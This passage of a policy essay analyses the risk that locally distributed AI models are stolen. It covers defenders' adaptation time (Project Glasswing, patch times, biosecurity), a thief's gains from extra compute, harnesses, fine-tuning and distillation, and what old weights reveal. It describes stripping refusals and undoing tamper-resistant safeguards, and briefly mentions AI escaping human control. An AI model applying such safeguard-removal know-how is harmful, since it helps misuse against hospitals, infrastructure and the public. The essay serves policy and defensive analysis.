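Leaks can also raise the baseline. Once anyone can download a stolen model, another developer can cite it to argue that distributing a slightly better one adds little risk. A developer that keeps its distributed models level with the best open ones may believe it adds no risk, while the capabilities available to criminals keep growing. Each increase also makes the theft of an older closed model look less important, because that model has a smaller lead over the ones anyone can download.

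Refusing to distribute a closed model would not take an equally capable free one out of circulation, so the objection doesn't refute premise 3. But a small marginal risk does not make the total risk acceptable. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter precautions for open models well below the frontier, but also want developers to periodically review whether the cumulative growth in capability has changed what is safe to release. In their framework, the answer depends partly on society's resilience, because a capability that would overwhelm unprepared defenders may do much less harm once they adapt.

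## Whether defenders adapt before the older model is stolen

Defenders can prepare between the day someone shows that a model can do something dangerous and the day a thief gets that model. Premise 4 is that this is enough time.

### Relative and absolute danger

A model's relative danger depends on how far ahead it is of the models other people have, so new releases reduce it. They don't reduce the model's absolute danger, which is the harm someone could do with it whatever other models exist.

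Suppose a model can break into a hospital's records system. A year later it may be far behind the newest models, but a stolen copy can still break in unless someone has fixed the flaw it exploits, replaced the software or disconnected the system from the internet.

The policy researcher Helen Toner similarly distinguishes between two policy targets in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A frontier target concerns whoever has the most advanced systems, while a fixed-capability target concerns a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid. An older model is worth less to a rival company or state, which wants to beat its competitors' models, but a criminal can still use it if it is good enough for the crime.

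Training a model to a given level of ability also costs less over time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Defenders will therefore eventually have to face most of the dangerous abilities, even if no model is stolen.

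Some people reply that defenders can always use the newest model against attackers who have older ones. Toner thinks this can partly work in some cases. A developer that distributes only older models keeps a stronger one for defence, but using it to find the flaw in the hospital's computers doesn't repair them.

### The adaptation buffer

Defenders need a warning to prepare in time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that a warning is likely, because abilities such as hacking and social manipulation will probably appear first in the best general-purpose models. Only a few companies with large computing budgets develop these models, and they can test for dangerous abilities before anyone else has access to them.

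Toner calls the time between a frontier model's appearance and the wide availability of equivalent models an "adaptation buffer". In that time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare, with or without using AI themselves. Toner suggests steps such as educating the operators of critical infrastructure and planning how the economy would recover from major cyberattacks.

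Toner offers this as an alternative to stopping the spread of dangerous models indefinitely. As an ability gets cheaper, a government trying to contain it would have to watch smaller and smaller groups and become more invasive. But Toner supports limited delays, including the current practice of keeping new models private for months before open equivalents appear. Distributing only older closed models is a similar delay. Better forecasts also lengthen the buffer, because defenders can start earlier.

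Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an ability without changing who has it. They mention model theft as one reason adaptation is needed. They sort the measures into avoidance, defence and remedy, and the table gives some of their examples.

| Measure | Purpose | Scam emails aimed at a company's secrets | Attacks on critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
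| Avoid | Make harmful use harder or more costly | Make staff's contact details harder to find | Detect intrusions better, agree with other countries on prosecution |
| Defend | Stop the attempt from succeeding | Train staff, let very few of them open sensitive files | Share information about threats, use AI in defence |
| Remedy | Limit the damage if it succeeds | Keep some false documents among the real ones | Build in spare capacity, plan rapid repairs, compensate victims |

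A company could take its staff directory offline in a day, but adding spare capacity to a power grid might take years. Defenders may therefore be partly protected long before they finish preparing. Little of this preparation happens automatically. Bernardi and colleagues point out that pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns, not only because pedestrians became more careful.

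### How long the lag has to be

Delaying a model's local distribution protects against a given harm only if the delay is longer than defenders need to adapt to that harm. The time a thief needs to break in also gives defenders time to adapt, but on a phone it may be close to zero.

Suppose defenders learn of an ability on the day a frontier model first has it, and need A months to prepare. As before, D is the distribution lag, t is the time the theft takes and O is the open-weight lag. Criminals get the ability either from the theft or from an open model, whichever comes first, so defenders are ready in time if:

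A ≤ min(O, D + t)

If they are not ready, the theft adds a period of exposure. It ends when defenders finish preparing, or when an open model would have brought the same danger anyway:

added exposure = max(0, min(A, O) − (D + t))

The table assumes an open-weight lag of six months and a theft one month after distribution. All the figures are in months.

| Time defenders need | Added by theft, no lag | Added, 2-month lag | Added, 4-month lag | Added, 6-month lag | Exposure to the open model in any case |
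|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

In the bottom row, a six-month lag stops the theft from adding any exposure, but only because an open model arrives first and defenders are unprepared for that too. This result depends on premise 3. Premise 4 can hold only for harms that defenders can prepare for within the open-weight lag. AISI put that lag at four to seven months for hacking and described it as preparation time.

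The calculation also assumes that developers announce the new abilities they find. If a company keeps one secret for three months, defenders start adapting three months late.

### Giving defenders the newest model first

The best test so far of whether defenders can use a buffer began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not release the model to the public, but gave access to organisations whose software many others depend on, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their code first. The effort, called Project Glasswing, began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more would join.

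Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) call this approach managed access in *Beyond Glasswing*. OpenAI runs its own programme, giving qualifying defenders different levels of access to its GPT-5.4-Cyber model, and aims to reach more of them.

Software companies used the head start quickly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Outsiders can't measure most of this work because, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing*, Anthropic's public count leaves out the fixes that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own software.

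That count covers open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Much of it depends on volunteer maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of its progress, with these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
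| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside review, so some may be false alarms. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of everything reported. Review limits progress even more than repair does. Even if the firms did all their reviewing after the April launch, they reviewed little more than 900 findings a month. At that rate, they would need more than two and a half years to review the findings that nobody has yet reviewed or reported.

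### Disputes over the count

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a much lower number of fixes. It counts 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reported 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. Over the next two months, the ledger's total rose by 15 while the dashboard's rose by 208, or about half, so fixes have stalled only by the ledger's count.

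Many findings are also less serious than they first appeared. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same flaws that way. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He analysed 34, rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The backlog is therefore less dangerous than its size suggests, but maintainers still have to spend time sorting it.

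Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, stopped its security operations from 17 September to 6 October so that people could rest. Gascón (2026) explains in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of this work on JavaScript projects. There was no emergency during the break, but the break used up three weeks of the buffer.

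Companies that repair their own code can fix flaws much faster than open-source maintainers. Anthropic's customers fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. Around the same time, in May, open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

This buffer seems to have lasted about seven months. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) uses three new simulated networks to compare it with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, anyone could download a model in November that was roughly as skilled as the one Anthropic had withheld in April. Nearly 4,500 of the reported open-source flaws remained unfixed at the start of November. But Anthropic had more than doubled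 the entries in its ledger since September, so maintainers may have had only a few weeks to fix many of them.

### From a published fix to an installed one

A fix protects people only once they install it, and publishing it can help attackers in the meantime by showing them where the flaw was. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn flaws that were known but not yet widely patched into working attacks. A thief with an older model therefore may not need to discover new flaws. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build attacks from public clues about a flaw, so developers gain less from keeping the details quiet while they prepare a fix. Attackers are already quick, with 71% of vulnerability exploitation starting within a week of disclosure, according to the security company Rapid7 (Pogorelec,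 2026).

Defenders are slower, but estimates of how much slower vary widely. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses more than a billion repair records from customers of the security company Qualys. The news site CyberScoop reports results from Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organisations, which drew on the Qualys data. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports an estimate by the credit rating company Moody's, based on flaws disclosed over two years.

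| What was timed | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a fix for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview | 2 weeks (average) | Anthropic |
| Closing a flaw that attackers already exploit, after detecting it | 9 days (median) | Abbasi |
| Patching such a flaw fully | 43 days (median) | CyberScoop |
| Patching such a flaw, after its disclosure | 87 days (median) | Poireault |
| Patching a flaw with no known exploitation | 107 days (median) | Poireault |

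The studies measure from different starting points and define "patched" differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Two weeks to write the fix plus Moody's 107 days to install it gives a rough total of 121 days, or four months, which is at the short end of AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag. A four-month distribution lag would be just long enough for defenders to patch a typical flaw if someone reported it on the first day.

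A median doesn't show how long the slower half takes. Among flaws that attackers were already exploiting in 2025, Abbasi found that 35% of cases were still open after 28 days, up from 27% the year before. About 9%, or 47 million cases, had no prospect of repair in the near term. An attacker who can scan the whole internet with a stolen model will find some of these. So for software, premise 4 can hold for a well-run company without holding for others.

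More effort may not help much. Qualys's customers closed more flaws in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the number of cases had grown nearly eightfold in four years. Verizon suggested that the data might show a "speed of light" for repair, a limit on the speed of any process that depends on human checks and approvals. Qualys has an interest in this conclusion because it sells security software and uses the finding to promote automated repair. Moody's data dates from February 2026, before Glasswing, and repair times may have changed since.

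Anthropic recommends safer default settings, detailed logs and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Even before a flaw is fixed, these precautions can keep an intruder who exploits it from getting much further.

So far, attackers have made little visible use of the flaws Claude found. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with finding 442 publicly catalogued flaws and identified two that attackers had exploited. This is only mildly reassuring, because few attackers are likely to have had a comparable model for most of that time.

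### Biological misuse

Defences against biological weapons fit the same framework. Companies that make DNA to order can avoid some attacks by screening orders for dangerous sequences. Stockpiles of masks and other protective equipment help defend people from infection. Disease monitoring, vaccines and treatments limit an outbreak that has already begun. Toner suggests all of these but notes that experts would be better placed to choose among them.

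The buffer has already started for some biological abilities. AISI reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Toner cites OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and concludes that society should already be preparing.

That buffer may be no longer than the one for hacking. On SecureBio's tests, the version of gpt-oss that Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned roughly matched o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months before gpt-oss. Both models were below OpenAI's "High" level, so the comparison does not show how long a more dangerous ability would take to spread.

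Covid-19 gives an idea of how long countermeasures take. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Western countries approved the first vaccines to have passed large trials eleven months later. This was exceptionally fast, and the doses still had to be manufactured and distributed. Even so, eleven months is longer than nearly all recent estimates of the open-weight lag.

That time is also counted from when scientists knew which virus they were fighting. Before an attack, defenders may not know what to make a vaccine against, so Toner favours measures that work against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine, broad-spectrum antivirals, and factories that can quickly switch to a new product. These are large research and building projects. A newer AI model might speed up vaccine design, but it would do less to shorten clinical trials or build factories.

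Screening DNA orders needs no medical breakthrough, so it could probably start sooner. But its protection depends on how many suppliers screen, because a criminal can look for one that does not. Monitoring similarly has gaps in regions that cannot pay for it.

A distribution lag of a few months is therefore too short for defenders to adapt to a new biological threat. The developer can still keep a theft from adding exposure by waiting to distribute the model until open models have the same ability, or by keeping that ability out of the distributed model, for example by filtering its training data.

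### Whether anyone uses the time

The condition assumes that defenders start work as soon as they are warned. Ee and Kraprayoon use China's experience of Covid-19 to show what happens when defenders do too little. After its first lockdowns, China contained the virus within its borders for about two years. But its vaccines were less effective than the mRNA vaccines used in the West, and too few vulnerable older people had taken them, so a large wave of deaths followed when China ended its "zero Covid" policy.

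They fear the same for cyber defence, because Glasswing's first partners were mostly large American companies that were already good at security. Hospitals, utilities and port authorities often run old systems and compete for security staff with richer employers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a similar worry from Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, that hospitals cannot change their tactics within a week as ransomware gangs can.

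Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help first, turn models into tools those defenders can run, and send engineers to install them. They cite a US health research agency that is spending more than $40 million on a programme to build tools that automatically find and patch flaws in hospitals' computer systems. Such work could help defenders adapt sooner, but training skilled staff may take years.

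People may also disbelieve the warning. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust its claims without the details. Managed access adds to the doubt because most outsiders can't try the model. Anthropic says it withholds the details because publishing unfixed flaws would help attackers. Independent tests partly address the doubt, and AISI's results showed that Mythos Preview was a large jump in hacking ability.

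Defenders may not always get a warning. Toner raises the possibility that someone will discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Thieves and criminals would have that ability on the same day as everyone else, and the age of a stolen model would not matter.

Holding back the newest model can also slow the defenders who need it. Hospitals and government agencies are among the customers who most want to run models on their own premises, so a distribution lag would leave them with an older model, while a company willing to send its code to a hosted service could use the best one. The loss may be modest, because hospitals buy most of their software, and the suppliers can check it with the newest hosted model and send out fixes. Older models also remain useful for defence, as the 2,100 repairs made with Claude Opus 4.7 show. Hugging Face used an open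 model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a security breach.

Some harms may never have an adequate defence. Toner accepts that critical infrastructure could be extremely hard to secure, and that AI may advance too quickly for society to cope with several new threats at once. Toner also does not apply the argument to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines smarter than themselves. Where no adequate defence is possible, a longer lag can postpone the danger but cannot satisfy premise 4.

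## Whether a stolen older model stays behind

Stolen weights no longer change, but a thief can still find ways to get better results from them. Premise 5 is that, even with these improvements, the stolen model stays well behind the developer's newer ones.

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls such improvements "non-model gains" because they do not come from a better base model. The table lists the three main kinds.

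| Gain | What the user adds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inference gain | More computation on each question | Longer reasoning, repeated attempts |
| Systems gain | Improvements made after the developer's standard training | Tools, software that plans and divides up the work, fine-tuning for a narrow purpose |
| Asset gain | Something the developer does not have | Classified data, government expertise, special hardware |

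A thief can also train the stolen model on answers from a newer hosted model. This process, called distillation, adds abilities from the newer model, so it could improve the old one more than the thief's own efforts would.

### More computation per question

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and can check that working or start again. Whoever runs the model decides how long it works on an answer. Goemans and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

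How much a model gains from extra tokens depends heavily on the subject. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic many more tokens than testers usually allow.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
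| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in programming are small partly because the usual limits were already high. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual limit. More computation seems to help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

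Hacking is one of those areas, since a break-in either works or doesn't. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found a similar pattern on simulated networks, with no sign of levelling off. An attempt using up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so a thief could easily afford a few attempts. But each further gain of the same size costs twice as much as the one before.

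Older models benefit less from a bigger token budget. Until late 2025, many models lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost. McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, stopped improving on the 32-step attack "The Last Ones" before using all of the 100 million tokens they allowed. Most models that developers now install at customers' sites are newer, so someone who stole one could expect to benefit more from a bigger budget.

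### One gain converted into months

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how extra tokens change a model's time horizon for hacking at 80% reliability. The figures are approximate.

| Tokens per task | A recent model behind the frontier | The frontier | Frontier's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 40 minutes | 2 hours | 3-fold |
| 50 million | 4 hours | 14 hours | 3.5-fold |

If time horizons double every T months, an improvement by a factor of F is worth:

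months = log₂(F) × T

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* bases its 4.7-month doubling time on tests at 2.5 million tokens per task. If a thief runs the weaker model in the table with 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, the model's time horizon grows six-fold, which equals log₂(6) × 4.7, or about 12 months of progress.

When both models get 2.5 million tokens, the frontier model can complete tasks three times as long as the stolen model can, which puts the stolen model 7.4 months behind. With 50 million tokens, the stolen model can complete tasks twice as long as the frontier model can with 2.5 million, which puts it 4.7 months ahead. But if the frontier model also gets 50 million, it can complete tasks 3.5 times as long as the stolen model can. Assuming the same doubling time for task length, the stolen model is then 8.5 months behind, slightly more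 than when both had 2.5 million.

These conversions are rough. Leaving any single model out of the trend gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months, which puts the thief's gain at 11 to 13 months. Frontier progress over the past year also looks about 60% faster at the larger budget, so the final gap of 8.5 months is probably too long. The tasks are self-contained hacking exercises, so the result may not hold for attacks on defended networks or for other subjects.

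### Better software and tools

The software around a model, often called a harness or scaffold, determines which tools it can use, what it keeps in memory and when it retries. A thief who takes only the weights has to find or build a harness, but this is not much of an obstacle. Good harnesses are public and, as Goemans and colleagues point out, anyone can copy a design once it is known. METR (2026) found that Claude Code and Codex, the specialised products of Anthropic and OpenAI, did no better than METR's own default harnesses.

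A good harness often improves a weak model more than a strong one. On programming tasks, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports GPT-4o scores from 23.2% to 38.8%, depending on the harness. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range is only 73.2% to 77.6%. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that the OpenHands harness beat a minimal one by 13.6 percentage points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by 5.5 points with Claude 4 Sonnet.

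For recent open-weight models, the choice of harness may hardly affect success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three of these models on 642 programming tasks. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, and the choice of model explained 2.7%. The harness had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one harness and 2.6 million with another.

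Evidence from outside programming suggests that the harness can have larger effects. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model tested, gained the most from the harness, and its accuracy varied by as much as 28 points depending on which one it used. Starace had predicted that the more capable models would depend less on the harness.

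A thief could also use newer models to improve the stolen one. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had AI models write harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and tested it on reasoning about other people's beliefs and intentions. With many of these harnesses, GPT-5.4-mini outperformed the larger GPT-5.4 without one. The larger model might have regained its lead with its own harness, but the result shows that a newer model can improve an older one without changing its weights.

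### Further training and private data

OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss (Wallace et al.) is a good test of what a well-funded thief could achieve by training a stolen model. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and letting the model search the web. In hacking, the model had never refused, and searching seldom helped. The researchers also tried training the model on a stronger model's successful attempts and having it choose among several possible next steps. None of these extra methods added more than four percentage points. According to OpenAI, its safety advisers concluded that the model still fell short of "High" capability in both fields.

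The researchers suggest that hacking improved so little because most failures involved general skills that OpenAI had already trained extensively. Someone who stole a polished commercial model would probably find that its developer had already made the easy improvements.

Models with less training have more room to improve. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) raised an open coding model's score on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting score, with the equivalent of eight hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. They used no stronger model and no outside information. However, the puzzles came from a competition for high-school students, and some of the gains came from repeated attempts, which are much harder against a live system that locks intruders out.

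A government that steals a model might have data the developer lacks, such as classified records of undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training computation would have, and they say the gain from secret data is very hard to estimate. The developer cannot measure that gain before distributing the model, or match it on a newer one, unless its own government shares similar data. Few thieves have such data, but those that do are also the best able to break into a data centre.

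### Refusals, monitoring and filtered data

Someone who holds the weights can remove the model's refusals and use it without the developer knowing. This doesn't make the model more capable, but it lets people use more of its ability for harm. A criminal may get more use from an old model that complies than from a newer hosted one that refuses and whose developer may close the account. Anyone can do the same with open-weight models, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of versions fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

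Tamper-resistant training aims to make a model keep its safeguards when someone retrains it. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so these methods can only make removing them harder. That may stop an amateur, but it only delays a skilled thief. A delay of weeks would add to the protection from distributing only older models, while a delay of a day would hardly matter.

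Filtering hazardous material out of the training data should last longer, because a thief cannot bring back knowledge that the model never had just by removing its refusals. The evidence is mixed:

- **Whole fields of science.** Several studies found that filtering an entire technical domain left a gap that further training did not easily fill. One such filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, though it also threw out many harmless documents.
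- **Behaviour and narrow topics.** Filtering has been less durable against toxic language, compliance with harmful requests and small areas of science.
- **Hacking.** Attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, so it is unclear whether a developer can remove one without the other.

OpenAI's own filtering, which roughly halved the amount of biology in several of the datasets used for gpt-oss, seems to have had little effect. Wallace and colleagues found gpt-oss no worse at biology than o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability without this reduction. More reassuringly, they also conclude that an attacker might gain little by training the model on the missing material. But a thief could still connect a filtered model to the web, where it can look up some of what it lacks.

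### The distillation advisory

A thief could distil from a newer hosted model by training the stolen model on the newer one's outputs. No case of this is publicly known, but American developers and officials say that Chinese companies have been distilling hosted models into their own on a large scale. Lawfare reports that in February 2026, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude across 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google described one campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini.

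On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI developers. They accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The table combines their account with Stan's (2026) summary in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

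| Company | Models allegedly distilled | Period | Alleged use or amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Many, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Since mid-2025 | Training Kimi K3 and K2 |
| Alibaba | Claude models and GPT-5 | Late 2025 | Programming and customer service skills |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini models | Late 2025 | Reasoning and programming in M2 |
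| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 models | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Programming and longer tasks in Step 4 |
| Z.ai | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | By mid-2026 | Billions of tokens |

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained this way. They allege that the companies hid their requests behind resellers and shared subscriptions.

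The advisory's accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills in detail but include no records an outsider could check. One of them also contains an error, since DeepSeek cannot have distilled GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. Those models came out in August and September of that year. The error is a reason to be careful with the details, though it doesn't show that the campaigns never happened.

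China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as common practice, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. The ministry did not say how much distillation the accused companies had done. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

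In an April memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that distilled models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He added that they do not reproduce the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Kimi K3 fits this description. It fell well short of the best American models on "The Last Ones", so if Moonshot did train it on Claude Fable 5, the training did not close the gap in long attacks.

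### Whether a rival who can distil needs stolen weights

A company with a good model of its own can distil into that model, and a company without one can start from an open-weight model. An older stolen model helps either company only if it is a better starting point, so it is useful only during the thief's head start. The six companies in the advisory would probably gain little from a closed model no better than their own.

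Stolen weights offer some things that distillation doesn't. The thief gets the whole model at once, including abilities that are blocked in the hosted version, and can query it indefinitely without paying the developer. Developers can also defend against distillation in ways that don't work once someone has the weights. NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they learn, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

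Stolen weights are therefore worth most to a thief who cannot afford to train a comparable model, such as a criminal group or a small state. A well-equipped rival has more to gain from the newest hosted model, and a longer distribution lag doesn't stop it from distilling that model.

### Scarce hardware and missing updates

The thief needs machines to run the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 2 terabytes of weights in the earlier trillion-parameter example would fill 25 of them. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the weights would fit on seven, though the model also needs memory for the text it is processing. A company or a well-funded gang could get this much hardware, but most individuals could not.

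Phone models need nothing of the kind. *Mingbird* (2026) runs models of 2 and 4 billion parameters on Windows computers.

A thief could rent processors from a cloud company instead. Goemans and colleagues discuss having such companies verify their customers or watch for unusual computing patterns. They find serious legal, commercial and technical obstacles, partly because customers expect privacy.

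Scarce hardware also limits the gains. A thief who spends 20 times as many tokens on each task can attempt only a twentieth as many tasks on the same machines. Someone planning a single break-in can accept this, but it would be expensive for a gang attacking thousands of companies or a business selling access to the model. Further training costs even more, and Wallace and colleagues assumed a budget of at least a million dollars for it.

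The thief also doesn't get the developer's corrections or new versions. The thief can train the stolen model on recent material, but learning new tasks often makes a model worse at old ones, which is one reason today's models mostly stay fixed after release. The developer can apply the same techniques to a better base model.

Goemans and colleagues accept that the base model still limits what the other gains can achieve, and that many impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. But they argue that as widely available models improve, more people can do dangerous things, even if the best models stay ahead.

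### When the lag shrinks

Extra computation and better software usually do little to help a rival company or state shorten the lag, because the developer can use them too. In AISI's figures, the frontier model's lead grew slightly when both models had more tokens. The lag shrinks if the rival has something the developer can't match, such as classified data or far more computing power to spend on each task, or if the rival can learn from the newer model's answers.

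The thief's head start over open-weight models is harder to extend. Anyone can give an open model more tokens, better tools or further training, so a stolen model that is level with the best open one will probably stay level. To extend the head start, the thief needs private data or training skills that users of open models lack.

Defenders have more to fear from these gains, because their safety depends on what the stolen model can do, not on how far it trails the newest one. In the worked example, someone who had tested both models only at 2.5 million tokens would not have expected any model to handle four-hour hacking tasks for another 4.7 months, but the thief could already do them with the older model. Testing each new model with large token budgets, its refusals removed and good software around it would prevent much of this surprise. Defenders would then be warned when the model first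 appeared and have the whole distribution lag to prepare.

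## What an older model reveals about the newer one

A thief may be able to use an old model to learn about the newer one or prepare attacks on it. This would contradict premise 6, which is that losing the old weights leaves the new model as safe as before. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which copied models helped attackers infer sensitive data or aim further attacks. How well this works against a successor depends on what the two models have in common.

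### What related models share

A developer building a new model often keeps the old model's architecture, much of its training data and its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The developer may also reuse the examples used to train the old model to refuse dangerous requests. Two models can share all this and still have entirely different weights, because pretraining starts from random numbers.

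The older and newer models are much more closely linked if both come from the same pretraining run. A developer can take the same pretrained weights and give them new post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions, reason and refuse. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 may share pretrained weights, since their pretraining loss was roughly the same. If so, anyone who stole GPT-4o would have had the foundation of the much stronger o3 and lacked only its post-training.

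Distillation makes a looser link, because the new model learns from the original's answers but has weights of its own.

A lag in months doesn't show which of these links exists. A model released six months before the newest one may share its pretraining run, while one released a month before may not.

### Design and training methods

Besides the architecture, the weights file contains measurable traces of the training methods. For example, an optimizer is the rule that adjusts the weights during training, and different optimizers produce weights with a different structure. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) compares models pretrained with two of them, AdamW and Muon, using a measure called stable rank:

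stable rank = sum of the squared singular values ÷ largest squared singular value

The singular values of a block of weights show how strongly it amplifies its input in different directions. A low stable rank means a few directions dominate. The stable rank was 65.75 with AdamW and 114.72 with Muon. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) also reports notably higher stable ranks for Muon.

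A thief could probably work out which optimizer a developer used, but would gain little from knowing it. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the 28 highest-scoring language models on one index, and every developer that disclosed its optimizer had used a variant of Adam or Muon.

The tokenizer may not be secret either. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists several that anyone can download, including those of Gemini and GPT-3. A thief who has the weights can also look for "glitch tokens", which are in the tokenizer's vocabulary but rarely appeared in the model's training data. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) explains that they arise when a developer builds the tokenizer from one collection of text and trains the model on another. They may therefore hint at what the developer collected but left out of the training data.

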